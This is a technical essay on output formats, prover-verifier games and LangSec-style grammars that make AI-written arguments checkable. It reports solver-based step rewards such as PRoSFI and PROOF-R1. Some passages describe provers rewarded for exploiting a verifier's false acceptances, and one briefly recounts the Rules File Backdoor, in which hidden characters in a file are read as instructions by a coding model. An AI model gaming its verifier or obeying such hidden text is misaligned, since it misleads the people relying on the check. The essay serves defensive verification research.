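# Restricting the format of AI-written arguments so that errors are easier to catch

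## Provers, verifiers and output formats

Language models now write arguments that the people relying on them could not have produced, such as mathematical proofs, audits of long schedules and long derivations. Requiring a set format is one way to make these arguments easier to check. For instance, the model may have to write numbered steps and cite the lines each step depends on. The checker rejects any argument that isn't in the required format without reading it.

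A *prover* is the system that produces an answer together with an argument for it. A *verifier* is the weaker model, program or person that accepts or rejects the argument. The *output format* is the set of arguments the prover may submit. The terms *prover* and *verifier* come from computational complexity theory, which studies how a verifier with little computing power can learn something from a powerful but untrusted prover. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) applied this arrangement to machine learning by training two neural networks against each other. In one of its tasks, the verifier must decide whether an image contains a blue plus sign. After training, the prover sends the coordinates of a spot in the image, and the verifier looks there. A pair of coordinates gives the prover very little room to mislead the verifier.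 If the image has no plus sign, the prover sends the coordinates of the most convincing patch it can find, and the verifier looks there and answers no.

### Completeness and soundness

A verifier can reject a correct argument, or it can make a *false acceptance* by accepting a wrong one. *Completeness* means that the verifier accepts the prover's correct arguments. *Soundness* means that it rejects every argument for a wrong answer, including arguments written to deceive it. Neither property is useful alone, because a verifier can be complete by accepting everything or sound by rejecting everything.

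*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives both conditions in symbols. Let x be a problem, π(x) the prover's solution, and v(x, z) the verifier's verdict on a solution z, where 1 means accept and 0 means reject.

- Completeness: for every x, if π(x) is correct, then v(x, π(x)) = 1.
- Soundness: for every x and every possible solution z, if z is incorrect, then v(x, z) = 0.

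Completeness concerns only what this one prover writes, while soundness covers every text that anyone could submit, so a verifier can do well on thousands of ordinary solutions and still be unsound. Kim and Lee also count a solution as correct whenever its final answer is right, even if the argument contains two mistakes that cancel out. Accepting such a solution is a false acceptance for anyone who wants to rely on the argument itself.

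Real verifiers fall short on both counts. A language model may reject a good argument for no reason or miss a flaw in a bad one. *Trust but Verify* (2026) reports that on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the answers its verifier accepted were hardly more accurate than the ones it rejected. People also make mistakes. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) study a human verifier who runs a series of small checks. They find that each extra check makes the verifier more likely to catch a false claim but also more likely to reject a true one. Their example is a conference schedule that is claimed to have no conflicts. Suppose the schedule has ten requirements and violates one. A reviewer who makes twenty checks, each on a requirement picked at random, will miss the conflict about 12% of the time. But if one in fifty checks wrongly fails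 a requirement the schedule meets, a schedule with no conflicts will pass all twenty checks only about 67% of the time.

### A worked example

A shop has 3 boxes of 12 pencils and 4 loose ones. A quarter of all the pencils are red. How many are not red?

In prose, a prover might answer: "Three boxes of twelve make 36 pencils, and the four loose ones bring the total to 40. A quarter of 40 is 10, so 30 pencils are not red." The same argument in numbered steps reads:

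1. Boxed pencils: 3 × 12 = 36
2. All pencils: 36 + 4 = 40 (from 1)
3. Red pencils: 40 ÷ 4 = 10 (from 2)
4. Pencils that are not red: 40 − 10 = 30 (from 2 and 3)

The numbered version has *local checkability*, which means a verifier can judge each step from that step and the few earlier ones it cites. The simplest verifier is a calculator that works out the left side of each equation and compares it with the right.

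If step 1 wrongly read 3 × 12 = 38, the later steps would become 42, 10.5 and 31.5. The calculator would flag only step 1, because the later calculations are correct given their inputs, so the check locates the error as well as detecting it.

If the planted error is instead that the prover takes a quarter of the boxed pencils, step 3 reads 36 ÷ 4 = 9 and step 4 reads 40 − 9 = 31. All four equations are true, so the calculator passes them, but the answer is wrong. Step 3 conflicts with a sentence of the problem that the calculator is never given. A person comparing step 3 with the problem could catch the mistake.

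Both kinds of error are common in practice. In the solutions supplied with GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 school word problems, special brackets enclose each calculation (*Integrating Arithmetic Learning Improves Mathematical Reasoning in Smaller Models*, 2025), so a program can extract the calculations and check them. According to *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2026), slips in arithmetic and algebra make up 23.2% of reasoning errors. The other frequent classes of error, which a calculator cannot detect, include ignoring a condition in the problem, adding one that is not there, and misreading one, as happened with the boxed pencils.

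Cutting an argument into small steps does not guarantee that people will judge the steps well. Zhang and colleagues give conditions under which a series of local checks meets targets for both kinds of error, while a single check of the whole argument with the same total effort does not. In their numerical example, they assume values for how demanding each check is. They also cite a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. Judgments of individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

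### The error space of free text

The *error space* of a format is the set of all wrong arguments a prover could submit within it. Nobody can describe that set for free text. In the pencil problem alone, a prover could misread a quantity, invent a condition ("assuming the loose pencils are all blue"), appeal to what shops usually stock, correctly solve a different problem, or go wrong in countless other ways.

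Researchers who try to list the possible errors keep having to leave the list open. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test*, sorted the faults in AI-written proofs of 200 problems into ten types, including circular reasoning, hidden assumptions and neglected edge cases, and then added an eleventh called "Others". Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Error Classification of Large Language Models on Math Word Problems*, didn't use a fixed list. They collected 304,865 wrong solutions from 15 models, had a language model describe what went wrong in each, and used a clustering algorithm to sort the descriptions into 39 groups. That number depends on the sample and on the statistical criteria for choosing it, so it is not a count of all possible errors. More usefully, they found that the mix of errors shifts as models improve. Failure to analyse boundary conditions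 was absent from the errors of GPT-3.5-turbo but made up 2.33% of those of the stronger GPT-4o, so a verifier trained only on the older model's errors would have had no examples of it.

Both models are long out of date, and errors in harder material can be harder to see. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) describes proofs that read fluently but go wrong in a few unjustified claims on which the rest depends. In all eight proofs that its author audited, the error was a premise introduced without support. Eight proofs is a small sample, but a quick reader lets this kind of error pass.

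Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) point out in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* that there is no known algorithm, both sound and complete, for judging whether an arbitrary piece of ordinary prose proves a mathematical result. Their own tests use NDL, a small formal language in which most steps name a rule of inference and the formulas it applies to. When an NDL proof fails, they can sort the first failure into one of six types, such as using a formula that has not yet been established or applying a rule to the wrong kind of formula. The list can be this short because the checker accepts only permitted steps and rejects everything else, so it does not have to identify errors in advance.

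### What a format gains and what it loses

Suppose the verifier is a hurried reader who, without a format, accepts a set of arguments A, some correct and some wrong. If a format permits only the arguments in a set F, the reader accepts only those in both A and F. The format may therefore remove some of the wrong arguments the reader would have accepted, and some of the correct ones, but it cannot add any of either kind. So for a fixed verifier and a fixed prover, a format cannot worsen soundness or improve completeness.

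If F allows only numbered equations, the reader can no longer fall for "most of the pencils are plainly not red, and 31 is the only figure that fits". But F also excludes a good argument: "Lay the pencils out in ten rows of four with one red pencil in each row. Three in every row are not red, which makes thirty." And F still allows the mistaken step 36 ÷ 4 = 9.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou measured a loss of this kind. They gave 24 models 400 problems in elementary logic and marked the same proofs twice, once with a strict NDL checker and once with a checker that allows slips of notation and minor misuse of rules but still rejects real logical errors. On average, models scored 19 percentage points lower with the strict checker. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94% with the lenient checker and 60% with the strict one. One of its proofs followed a sound plan but failed the strict check because it grouped a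 chain of "and"s from the left, where NDL groups them from the right. The two best models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, lost only six and seven points, so the penalty for such slips may well keep shrinking.

People who propose a format expect both the prover and the verifier to adapt to it. The prover can learn to write in F, so that it gives the argument about ten rows as 10 × 3 = 30 with a line of justification. Once every argument is a list of equations, a calculator, which does not get tired, can replace the hurried reader. The calculator may accept a long proof that the reader would have wrongly rejected, which would increase completeness. A format's value therefore depends on how good a verifier it makes possible and how much worse the prover gets at finding answers when it has to write that way.

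### From free prose to formal proof

Formats differ in how much of an argument they specify. The table shows the step about red pencils in four such formats.

| Format | The step about red pencils | What a program can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Free prose | "A quarter of them are red, so that's ten." | Very little, until something has found the claim and worked out what "them" refers to |
| Prose in fixed slots | Claim: 10 pencils are red. Evidence: "a quarter of all the pencils are red"; there are 40 pencils. | Whether each slot has content, and whether the quoted words occur in the problem |
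| Steps with a named rule | Line 3: red = 40 ÷ 4 = 10. Rule: substitute line 2 into the premise "red = all ÷ 4". | Whether the rule, applied to the cited lines, yields line 3 |
| Fully formal proof | Part of a machine-checked proof that (3 × 12 + 4) − (3 × 12 + 4) ÷ 4 = 30 | Whether the whole derivation is valid |

*QED* (2026), a system of AI agents that writes proofs for open problems in mathematics, has its prover fill in fixed slots. Whenever the prover cites a theorem, it must give the exact statement, the source, and a check that the theorem's conditions hold there. It must also tag its hardest original steps and spell them out without words like "clearly" or "obviously". Controlled natural language, a restricted English that a program can parse, falls between slots and formal proof. *Visored* (2026), a prover that uses controlled natural language, traces the approach to Mizar, a system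 that has accepted proofs in a mathematical vernacular since the 1970s. Proof assistants such as Lean require the most restrictive format of these, a formal language in which a small trusted core checks every proof.

A stricter format can let a program check every step of an argument without making the argument easier for a person to read. Arkoudas and Batzoglou note that a single line of Lean can stand for thousands of elementary steps in a more basic system, and that the fully expanded proof is opaque even to experienced users.

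The chance of catching the boxed-pencils error also depends on the format. In fixed slots, the words "all the pencils" would appear next to the number 36, where a reader has a fair chance of noticing the mismatch. With named rules, the substitution fails because line 1 counts only the boxed pencils. But that works only if somebody has written the premise correctly. If the prover itself turns the problem into symbols and writes "red = boxed ÷ 4", every later step passes. Lean will certify that (3 × 12 + 4) − (3 × 12) ÷ 4 = 31, which is true but doesn't answer the shop's question. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, calls the result of such an unnoticed mistranslation a "confidently wrong certificate".

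The translation can also happen on the verifier's side. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) lets undergraduates write proofs in any format, then uses language models to translate the proofs into Lean and the checker's verdict back into plain language. The translator could repair a flawed step or change the argument without the student noticing, so the system shows students its interpretation of each step for them to confirm.

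People who accept the basic trade-off still disagree about how strict the format should be and who should impose it. The strictest view comes from LangSec (language-theoretic security), a school of computer security which holds that every input should belong to a language simple enough for a program to check in full before anything uses it. Another approach is to require formal steps that each name a rule. A looser one is to keep ordinary language and fix only the template, with places for premises, evidence and conclusion. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) prescribed no format. They trained a strong prover against a weaker verifier on school mathematics.

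The four views disagree about how many correct answers a prover loses when it has to write in the required format, which correct arguments it can no longer express, and how many mistakes like the quarter of the boxed pencils go undetected even when every step passes.

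## The case for a language simple enough for a program to decide

LangSec grew out of attempts to explain why some software stays insecure however often people fix it. In 2011, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, in *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, traced the problem to the design of input formats. Browsers, databases and network equipment all accept data from strangers, and many data formats make it very hard or impossible for a program to tell valid data from invalid. They proposed designing formats that are simple to check, and checking each input in full before doing anything else with it.

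A prover's argument is also data from a source the verifier has no reason to trust. How much of the remedy applies to these arguments depends on what a program can decide about a text.

### Inputs as a language

In formal language theory, a *language* is a set of strings, and a *grammar* is a finite set of rules that generates them. A *recognizer* is a program that decides whether a string belongs to a given language.

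Every program that takes input contains a recognizer, whether or not its author meant to write one. The inputs that get through make up the language the program accepts in practice. According to LangSec's short position statement, *Language-theoretic Security*, programmers who handle input ad hoc end up with checks that are scattered through the code and don't match what they assume about the data. Momot, Bratus and colleagues call this habit "shotgun parsing" in *The Seven Turrets of Babel*. By the time a late check fails, the program has already acted on part of the bad input.

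Attackers use inputs that the code accepts but the programmer didn't intend. Sassaman and colleagues describe an exploit as a program in the form of an input. It runs on a "weird machine" that nobody designed, made up of the target's bugs and ordinary features. The Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, shows that even a small difference between intended and accepted inputs can be exploited. An attacker sent a request with a stated length greater than that of the data it contained. Such a request isn't valid under the protocol, but OpenSSL processed it anyway and sent back whatever was next to the data in memory.

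### Five classes of grammar

LangSec ranks languages by the Chomsky hierarchy, which orders them by how powerful a machine must be to check them. The two questions that matter for each class are whether a string belongs to the language (*membership*) and whether two grammars describe the same language (*equivalence*). A question is *decidable* if some program answers every instance of it correctly and always stops.

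| Class | Machine needed | Example | Membership decidable? | Equivalence decidable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Fixed memory | Packets with fixed-length fields | Yes | Yes |
| Deterministic context-free | One stack, no guessing | Nested brackets | Yes | Yes |
| Context-free | One stack, with guessing | Palindromes | Yes | No |
| Context-sensitive | Memory in proportion to the input | A number followed by exactly that many letters | Yes, but sometimes very slowly | No |
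| Unrestricted | A Turing machine, with unlimited memory | Descriptions of programs that eventually stop | No | No |

For an unrestricted language, the most anyone can count on is a program that accepts every string in the language but may run forever on the others. *Seventy Years of Parsing* (Lucas, Anantharaman and Smith) explains that textbooks call such a program a recognizer and reserve "decider" for one that always stops.

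LangSec sets its limit below the general context-free languages, even though a program can still decide whether an input belongs to one of them, because most formats have several implementations and security often depends on all of them reading a message the same way. No general method can test this equivalence for languages above the limit, and Momot and colleagues admit that the method for those below it is hardly practical for software developers. They advise using a tool that generates the parser (the code that reads and checks the input) directly from the grammar.

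The 2011 papers mistakenly treat "unambiguous" and "deterministic" context-free grammars as the same thing. As O'Connor (2026) notes in *CBCL*, every deterministic context-free language has an unambiguous grammar, but the reverse is false. For example, even-length palindromes have an unambiguous grammar, but a machine reading from left to right cannot detect when it has reached the middle. Removing ambiguity alone therefore does not guarantee the decidable equivalence that LangSec calls for.

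### Two principles of design

Sassaman and colleagues' first principle, "Starve the Turing Beast", is that an input language should be no more complex than its job requires, and the parser no more powerful than the language requires. If messages never need to contain other messages, the format shouldn't allow nesting. This limits attackers, who can use whatever computing power the parser has. TrueType fonts, for example, contain a small programming language for scaling letters. Momot and colleagues describe an attack that first exploited a memory bug and then used this language to manipulate the core of the operating system.

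The second principle is that programs which exchange messages are secure together only if their parsers do equivalent computations. This conflicts with Postel's Law, an old rule of internet engineering that programmers should be strict in what they send and liberal in what they accept. If two programs each repair a malformed message in their own way, they may end up with different messages.

### One certificate, two readings

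When a browser connects to a bank, the bank's site presents an X.509 certificate, a file in which a certificate authority vouches that the holder owns a particular internet name. The authority and the browser usually read the file with different software. Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011), in *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, describe how an attacker can exploit this:

1. The attacker asks the authority for a certificate whose name field contains PayPal's address, then a null character (a byte with the value zero), then a domain the attacker owns.
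2. The authority's software stores text as a length followed by characters, so it treats the null like any other character. It sees a name ending in the attacker's own domain, which is a valid if odd request, and the authority signs.
3. The attacker presents the certificate to a browser whose software treats a null as the end of the text. The browser sees only PayPal's address.
4. The signature is genuine, so the browser accepts the attacker's site as PayPal's.

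Both programs follow a common convention for storing text, and neither looks broken by itself. Ali and Smith write in *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns* that bugs of this type come from the interaction of components that may each appear free of bugs.

Sassaman and colleagues also state the problem in symbols. Let M be the message, E the sender's encoding, and D the receiver's decoding. The receiver gets the intended message only if D(E(M)) = M. In the PayPal case, M is the long name, and D(E(M)) is only the part before the null. To find such mismatches, they give two implementations the same input and compare the resulting structures. In 2009, this technique found more than 20 differences among the libraries that read X.509 certificates. One certificate had four names, the last a wildcard. OpenSSL returned only the first name, Internet Explorer accepted both bank names in the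 middle, and Firefox accepted every possible name.

People are still finding bugs of this type. In *Interview with Sergey Bratus* (Farrow, 2020), Bratus, one of LangSec's founders, said there was no effective way to search for them by feeding programs random inputs (*fuzzing*). The workshop abstracts published by LangSec (2026) describe one successful search. Justin Applegate and Andreas Kellas generated test files for pickle, a Python format often used to save machine-learning models, and ran them through Python's three built-in implementations. They found 14 new discrepancies, four of which let an attacker get past security scanners like those on the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. Pickle has no written specification, so they had to write a grammar themselves.

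Momot and colleagues reviewed the 47 security flaws reported in OpenSSL between January 2015 and June 2016, and estimated that better input handling would have averted 35. They traced 13 of these mainly to scattered checks and 11 to code that processed invalid input instead of rejecting it. They traced none to a language more complex than deterministic context-free. The estimate comes from LangSec advocates who knew what each flaw was when they judged it. Even if it is accurate, it supports defining valid input and checking it in full much more than it supports the limit on grammar class. The PayPal attack supports the same conclusion, since two programs could disagree about a null character even in the simplest regular language.

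### Objections and replies

Wood and Harang objected in *Grammatical Inference and Language Frameworks for LANGSEC* (2015) that the language has to be "cooked in" at design. Its designers must define it in advance, make it complete for the application, and keep it within its grammar class as the application grows. This is hard because real systems keep acquiring unplanned features.

Wood and Harang suggested inferring a grammar from messages already in use. However, even for regular languages, no single method can learn all of them from valid examples alone. The learner also needs invalid examples, or the language must come from a narrower family, such as fixed text with gaps.

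O'Connor's reply is CBCL, a language that software agents can extend while using it to exchange messages. It has eight basic message types. An agent can define a new type and send the definition to others, but only as a template that expands into the basic types. The template may not refer to itself or redefine a basic type, and it must stay within fixed limits on size and checking time. Each new message carries the name of its dialect, which determines which rules the parser applies. O'Connor proved in Lean that the whole language stays deterministic context-free however many dialects the agents install.

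This answers the objection for new vocabulary, but not for an application that needs a more complex kind of structure. Both cases would arise in a format for mathematical arguments. A definition that only abbreviates a longer expression could work like a CBCL template. A recursive definition, such as that of the factorial, could not, because CBCL forbids recursion.

Another objection is that existing protocols are already too complex. Sassaman and colleagues themselves classify a format as at least context-sensitive if the value of one part affects the structure of another. That includes most network protocols, because they have fields that contain the length of other fields. Lucas and colleagues also find that the classic hierarchy fits real formats poorly, and they survey newer classes, some of which were developed to handle length fields.

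LangSec's main reply is to use only a simpler part of the language. A tool called Dejector does this for SQL, the database query language. It starts from a list of queries an application is known to need and deletes every rule of the SQL grammar that those queries don't use. The remaining grammar accepts only queries with the same structure as those on the list. This approach suits arguments quite well, because nobody can simplify mathematical English as a whole, but a designer can select a small part of it and require provers to stay within it.

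The third objection is that a well-formed input can still do harm, such as a payment order that names the wrong account. LangSec's founders mostly agree. Sassaman and colleagues write that a correct parser reduces what an attacker can reach but "lacks the magical power to make the system unexploitable". Their formal treatment leaves out cases where two programs decode a message correctly and then respond to it differently. Momot and colleagues say that a program may still have other checks to do after the parser accepts a message, such as verifying a signature.

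### LangSec and language models

Researchers have only recently applied LangSec to language models. When von Hippel and Miyazono wrote *AI Security is a LangSec Problem* in 2025, they knew of just one earlier study. They looked at structured outputs, where a model replies in a set data format, and tool calls, where it issues commands to other software. A company that routes requests to language models told them that about 21% of its customers' requests involved structured outputs and about 33% involved tool calls. They argue that a parser cannot assume anything about this output, because a popular setting for structured output did not guarantee the requested structure and an attacker might steer a model into writing something that exploits a flaw in the parser.

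They were concerned with the safety of the software that reads the output, and didn't ask whether a well-formed answer is correct, which is what a verifier needs to know. In one of their cases, an attack called the Rules File Backdoor, a configuration file contains hidden characters that a person doesn't see but a coding model reads as instructions. The person and the model read different text, just as the authority and the browser read different names. The same thing could happen when a person and a model both check an argument. A format that allows only a short list of visible characters would prevent this particular attack.

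O'Connor goes further and says that deciding whether an arbitrary message in ordinary language will cause harmful behaviour requires solving undecidable problems. That may be true of an agent that can run any code in response, but not of a verifier that only returns a verdict. A neural network does a limited amount of arithmetic for each token (word or piece of a word) it reads or writes, so it always stops if its operators cap the number of tokens. Membership in the set of arguments it accepts can therefore be decided by running the verifier, with any random choices fixed, and reading its verdict.

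The difficulty is closer to the equivalence problem, though this extends LangSec's argument and is not a claim made in the LangSec work itself. Let A be the set of arguments the verifier accepts and C the set of correct ones. Soundness requires every member of A to be in C. Nobody can establish this for a neural verifier that reads free prose, because A depends on billions of learned numbers, with no grammar to inspect, and C has no definition that a program could apply. As Arkoudas and Batzoglou pointed out, there is no known algorithm for judging proofs in prose. People comparing two X.509 parsers have an advantage here, since they start with two programs that are supposed to do the same thing.

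A verifier that reads texts of limited length accepts a finite set, so undecidability isn't strictly the obstacle here either. In principle, someone could go through every possible text. Lucas and colleagues note that most file formats are also technically finite, so a program could look inputs up in a table, but the table would have more entries than there are atoms in the universe. In practice, people can test a neural verifier only on a sample of arguments, and training a prover to produce arguments the verifier accepts can reward it for finding those on which A and C differ, much as the researchers who studied X.509 looked for inputs on which two libraries differed.

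A format with a grammar lets the designer split the verifier into two parts, one that decides whether an argument is in the format and one that judges the arguments that are. The designer can then establish exactly which inputs the first part accepts. O'Connor did this for CBCL by proving in Lean that the parser accepts every message the grammar allows and nothing else. Computer scientists also call these two properties completeness and soundness, but here the words refer only to form, so a sound parser can accept a false argument.

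A designer who tightens a format's grammar may want a program to confirm that the new version admits nothing the old one excluded. This requires checking containment rather than equivalence, and Sassaman and colleagues note that containment is undecidable even for deterministic context-free grammars, LangSec's usual limit. Containment is decidable for regular grammars, which gives a template with no nesting an advantage over one that needs a deterministic context-free grammar.

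A grammar also does little to catch errors in slots that hold free text. CBCL's example of a basic message contains the text "The meeting is at 3pm". The parser checks the message's structure, but the quoted text can be almost anything. If a format for arguments has a slot for a free-text explanation, a prover can make any mistake there that it could make in prose.

### Form, derivation and truth

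A regular grammar can describe the form of each line in the four numbered steps about the pencils. Checking the steps against that grammar shows only whether they have the right form, so it would not catch an error such as 3 × 12 = 38, which has the same form as 3 × 12 = 36.

Checking the derivation also requires checking that the calculations are correct and that the 36 in step 2 is the same 36 that step 1 produced. If numbers can be of any length, a context-free grammar cannot in general enforce this kind of agreement between distant parts of a text. So a useful proof checker has to do work that LangSec's limit would keep out of the parser. The natural design is to check the form with a simple grammar, then use a separate program to compare each line with the lines it cites. This fits Momot and colleagues' advice to finish parsing before any other processing. The comparison is easier if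 the format requires each step to name a rule.

Formal logic shows why it helps for a prover to write out the derivation. In first-order logic, the standard language for formalizing mathematics, a derivation is a finite list of formulas. Each one is a premise or an axiom, or follows from earlier formulas by one of a few fixed rules. A program can check each formula in turn and stop at the end of the list, so whether a text is a valid derivation is decidable. But Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every statement, whether a derivation exists. A program can generate derivations one after another until it finds one for the statement, but if there isn't one, it may search forever.

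A prover that submits a derivation has already done the search, so the verifier only has to check whether that derivation proves the statement. A simple program can do this, but no program can always decide whether a statement is a theorem. Because a strict format replaces the harder task with the simpler one, the case for it here is stronger than anything in LangSec's original case.

A decidable question can still take too much computation to answer. If the pencil format allowed powers, a prover could write 9^(9^(9^9)) on one side of an equation, and a calculator would never finish evaluating it in practice. CBCL caps nesting depth at 64 levels, expanded messages at 8,192 characters and the time for checking a new dialect at one second. A proof format would need similar limits, which would also rule out some correct but very long proofs.

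A valid derivation can still start from the wrong premises, as in the mistranslated pencil problem. O'Connor runs into a similar limit with messages, because CBCL cannot formally constrain what a new message type means. An agent that defines one can attach worked examples to show what it intends. Even when nobody disputes the premises, Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 implies that any consistent proof system with checkable rules and enough arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof. A prover confined to such a system may therefore be right about a statement but have no derivation to submit.

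## The case for formal steps that each name a rule

If a prover writes its argument in logic, a program called a solver can check whether one formula follows from others, and no language model has to judge whether the argument is convincing. This matters most in training, which can reward a prover for finding a learned judge's mistakes. Confident wording does not affect a solver. The approach depends on whether language models can write the formulas and on how much of an argument formulas can express.

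Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, first tried the strictest format, asking Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, to follow its reasoning steps with proofs in Lean. Few of the proofs compiled, and those that did relied heavily on general-purpose commands such as "simp", which tries Lean's stock simplifications. Such a proof can establish a result without showing how it follows. Chen and colleagues then designed PRoSFI, a less demanding format in which the model states what each step concludes and depends on, and leaves the proof to a solver.

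### A derivation in the PRoSFI format

The model may reason freely first. It then writes its argument as a list of steps in JSON, a common text format for structured data. Each step has four fields:

- an identifier, such as "s1"
- the premises and earlier steps it depends on, which must number fewer than five
- one new formula
- the inference rule that produces the formula

The identifier and formula of the last step must match one of the answer options.

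One of the published examples is about two people, Hattie and Candy. Let C(x) mean that x has moral courage, S(x) that x stands up for their principles, and R(x) that x gains the community's respect. The premises are:

- h1: S(Hattie) → R(Hattie)
- h2: S(Candy) → R(Candy)
- h3: C(Hattie)
- h4: for every x, C(x) → S(x)

The question is whether the statement "Hattie does not gain respect" is true or false. The right answer is "false", or in symbols the double negative ¬¬R(Hattie). Deriving it takes three steps.

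| Identifier | Depends on | New formula | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | h4 | C(Hattie) → S(Hattie) | Universal instantiation: what holds for everyone holds for Hattie |
| s2 | h3, s1 | S(Hattie) | Modus ponens: from "if A then B" and A, infer B |
| h_goal_false | h1, s2 | ¬¬R(Hattie) | Modus ponens |

In JSON, the second step looks like this:

```
{"id": "s2", "dependencies": ["h3", "s1"],
 "conclusion": "S(Hattie)", "rule": "Modus Ponens"}
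```

The checker tests each step separately, using a solver to search for a situation in which all the cited formulas are true and the new one is false. For the last step, Hattie would have to stand up for her principles and gain no respect, but under h1, she gains respect if she does. No such situation exists, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable" and the step passes. The first two steps pass in the same way.

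Now suppose the last step cites h2, the premise about Candy, instead of h1. The answer is still right, and a reader could easily miss the slip because the two premises differ only in a name. But the cited formulas no longer rule out a situation in which Hattie stands up for her principles and gains no respect. The solver finds such a situation and returns "satisfiable", so the last step fails while s1 and s2 still pass.

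This test doesn't check the rule field, so s2 would still pass if it named the wrong rule. The prover could even skip the derivation and write a single step that cites h1, h3 and h4 and concludes ¬¬R(Hattie). The solver would accept that step because it is valid and has only three dependencies, but a reader would learn as little from it as from a one-command Lean proof. The trained model's published answer to this problem already merges the first two steps and gives the rule as "Universal Instantiation + Modus Ponens", although its instructions were to name a single rule.

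### Rewarding the whole answer

Chen and colleagues used these checks in reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each problem, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. An answer receives a reward of 1.0 if it is right and every step passes, 0.3 if it is right but some step fails, 0.1 if it is wrong but in the correct format, and 0 otherwise. The derivation that cites the premise about Candy would receive 0.3.

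Chen and colleagues trained the model on 769 problems from ProverQA, a collection of computer-generated logic puzzles that gives every premise in both English and logic. The prover therefore never has to turn the problem into symbols, a step where it could mistranslate the pencil problem. For comparison, they trained the same model with a reward for right answers alone, and again with a reward for Lean proofs. They tested all three versions on ProverQA's hard problems and on an extra, harder set.

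| Training | Hard: right answer | Hard: right answer and valid argument | Extra: right answer | Extra: right answer and valid argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for answers only | 91.3% | 22.0% | 87.0% | 11.9% |
| Reward for Lean proofs | 92.3% | 33.1% | 83.2% | 10.5% |
| PRoSFI | 93.0% | 76.1% | 91.9% | 56.1% |

The untrained model answered only 46.0% of the hard problems correctly. Rewarding answers alone taught it to find the correct ones but not to argue for them. In one case, the model reasoned that a community-oriented person is not self-centred and must therefore be selfless. This is plausible in English, but a solver would have rejected the step because no premise connected the words in that way.

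The figures for valid arguments come from a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, not the solver, so the evidence for doing without a learned judge depends partly on one. Chen and colleagues checked its verdicts on 20 outputs by hand and found them accurate, though slightly too strict towards PRoSFI. Five of the ten PRoSFI outputs in that sample still contained an invalid deduction, and another misnamed a rule.

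The same pattern appeared with "knights and knaves" puzzles, in which each character either always lies or always tells the truth. On puzzles with eight characters, one more than the model saw in training, PRoSFI raised the share of right answers from 94.3% to 97.4% and the share with valid arguments from 47.9% to 80.9%.

### Rewarding each step

PRoSFI's reward ignores the rule names and gives the same 0.3 to an answer with one bad step as to an answer with ten. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) addresses both weaknesses with a method called PROOF-R1. It keeps the four fields but allows only nine names in the rule field. Eight are rules of inference, such as implication elimination (another name for modus ponens) and disjunctive syllogism (from "A or B" and "not A", infer B). The ninth, goal binding, is for the final step, which links the derivation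 to an answer option.

The checker goes through the steps in order and scores each one:

- 0 if the step is malformed
- 0.1 if it is well formed but its conclusion does not follow from the formulas it cites
- 0.3 if the conclusion follows but does not fit the named rule, or adds nothing new
- 1.0 if it passes every check

A later step can build only on conclusions that have passed. In one published case, Jayceon has no raw talent, and he either has raw talent or is dedicated, but not both, so he must be dedicated. The untrained Qwen2.5 model concluded that he is not, and named a rule that did not fit. The solver found a counterexample, and the rule check failed too. The model's next step used the rejected conclusion to support a wrong answer, and the checker reported a missing dependency because that conclusion was not available for use. After training, the model derived that Jayceon is dedicated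 and reached the right answer in three steps, all of which passed.

In outline, the training signal for a single step is

A = 3(R − b) + mO

Here R is the step's score and b is the recent average score of steps that name the same rule. O compares the final answer with the model's other attempts at the same problem. A program traces the dependencies back from the answer and sets m to 1 if the answer depends on the step and 0 if it doesn't. If steps naming a certain rule have recently averaged 0.6, a step that passes every check gets 3 × (1.0 − 0.6) = 1.2 from the first term, while one whose conclusion doesn't follow gets 3 × (0.1 − 0.6) = −1.5.

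The first term still rewards a valid step that the answer never uses, so the model has some incentive to pad its proofs, but it does not seem to have done so. Qwen2.5's responses averaged about 355 tokens both before and after PROOF-R1 training, compared with 836 when the reward covered only the format and the final answer.

Zhang and colleagues trained four small models on ProverQA. On the hard problems, the trained models did as follows.

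| Model | Right answers | Steps whose conclusion follows | Steps that also fit their named rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.8% | 43.3% | 11.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 44.9% | 58.7% | 19.4% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 80.2% | 90.8% | 83.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.6% | 93.6% | 90.2% |

Training helped every model, but the two weaker ones still named a fitting rule in fewer than one step in five. On the hard problems, the share of GLM-Z1-9B's steps that fitted the rule they named rose from 41.9% to 83.2%. Both parts of the training signal contributed. Qwen3-8B reached only 57.7% on this measure when trained without the step scores, and 85.7% when trained without dependency tracing.

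These percentages count valid steps, but a proof is valid only if all its steps are. Across all difficulty levels, 94.4% of Qwen3-8B's steps fitted the rule they named. If steps failed independently, about 75% of five-step proofs would be fully valid. The true share is probably higher, because when one step is rejected, the steps that cite it are rejected too, so the failures fall in fewer proofs.

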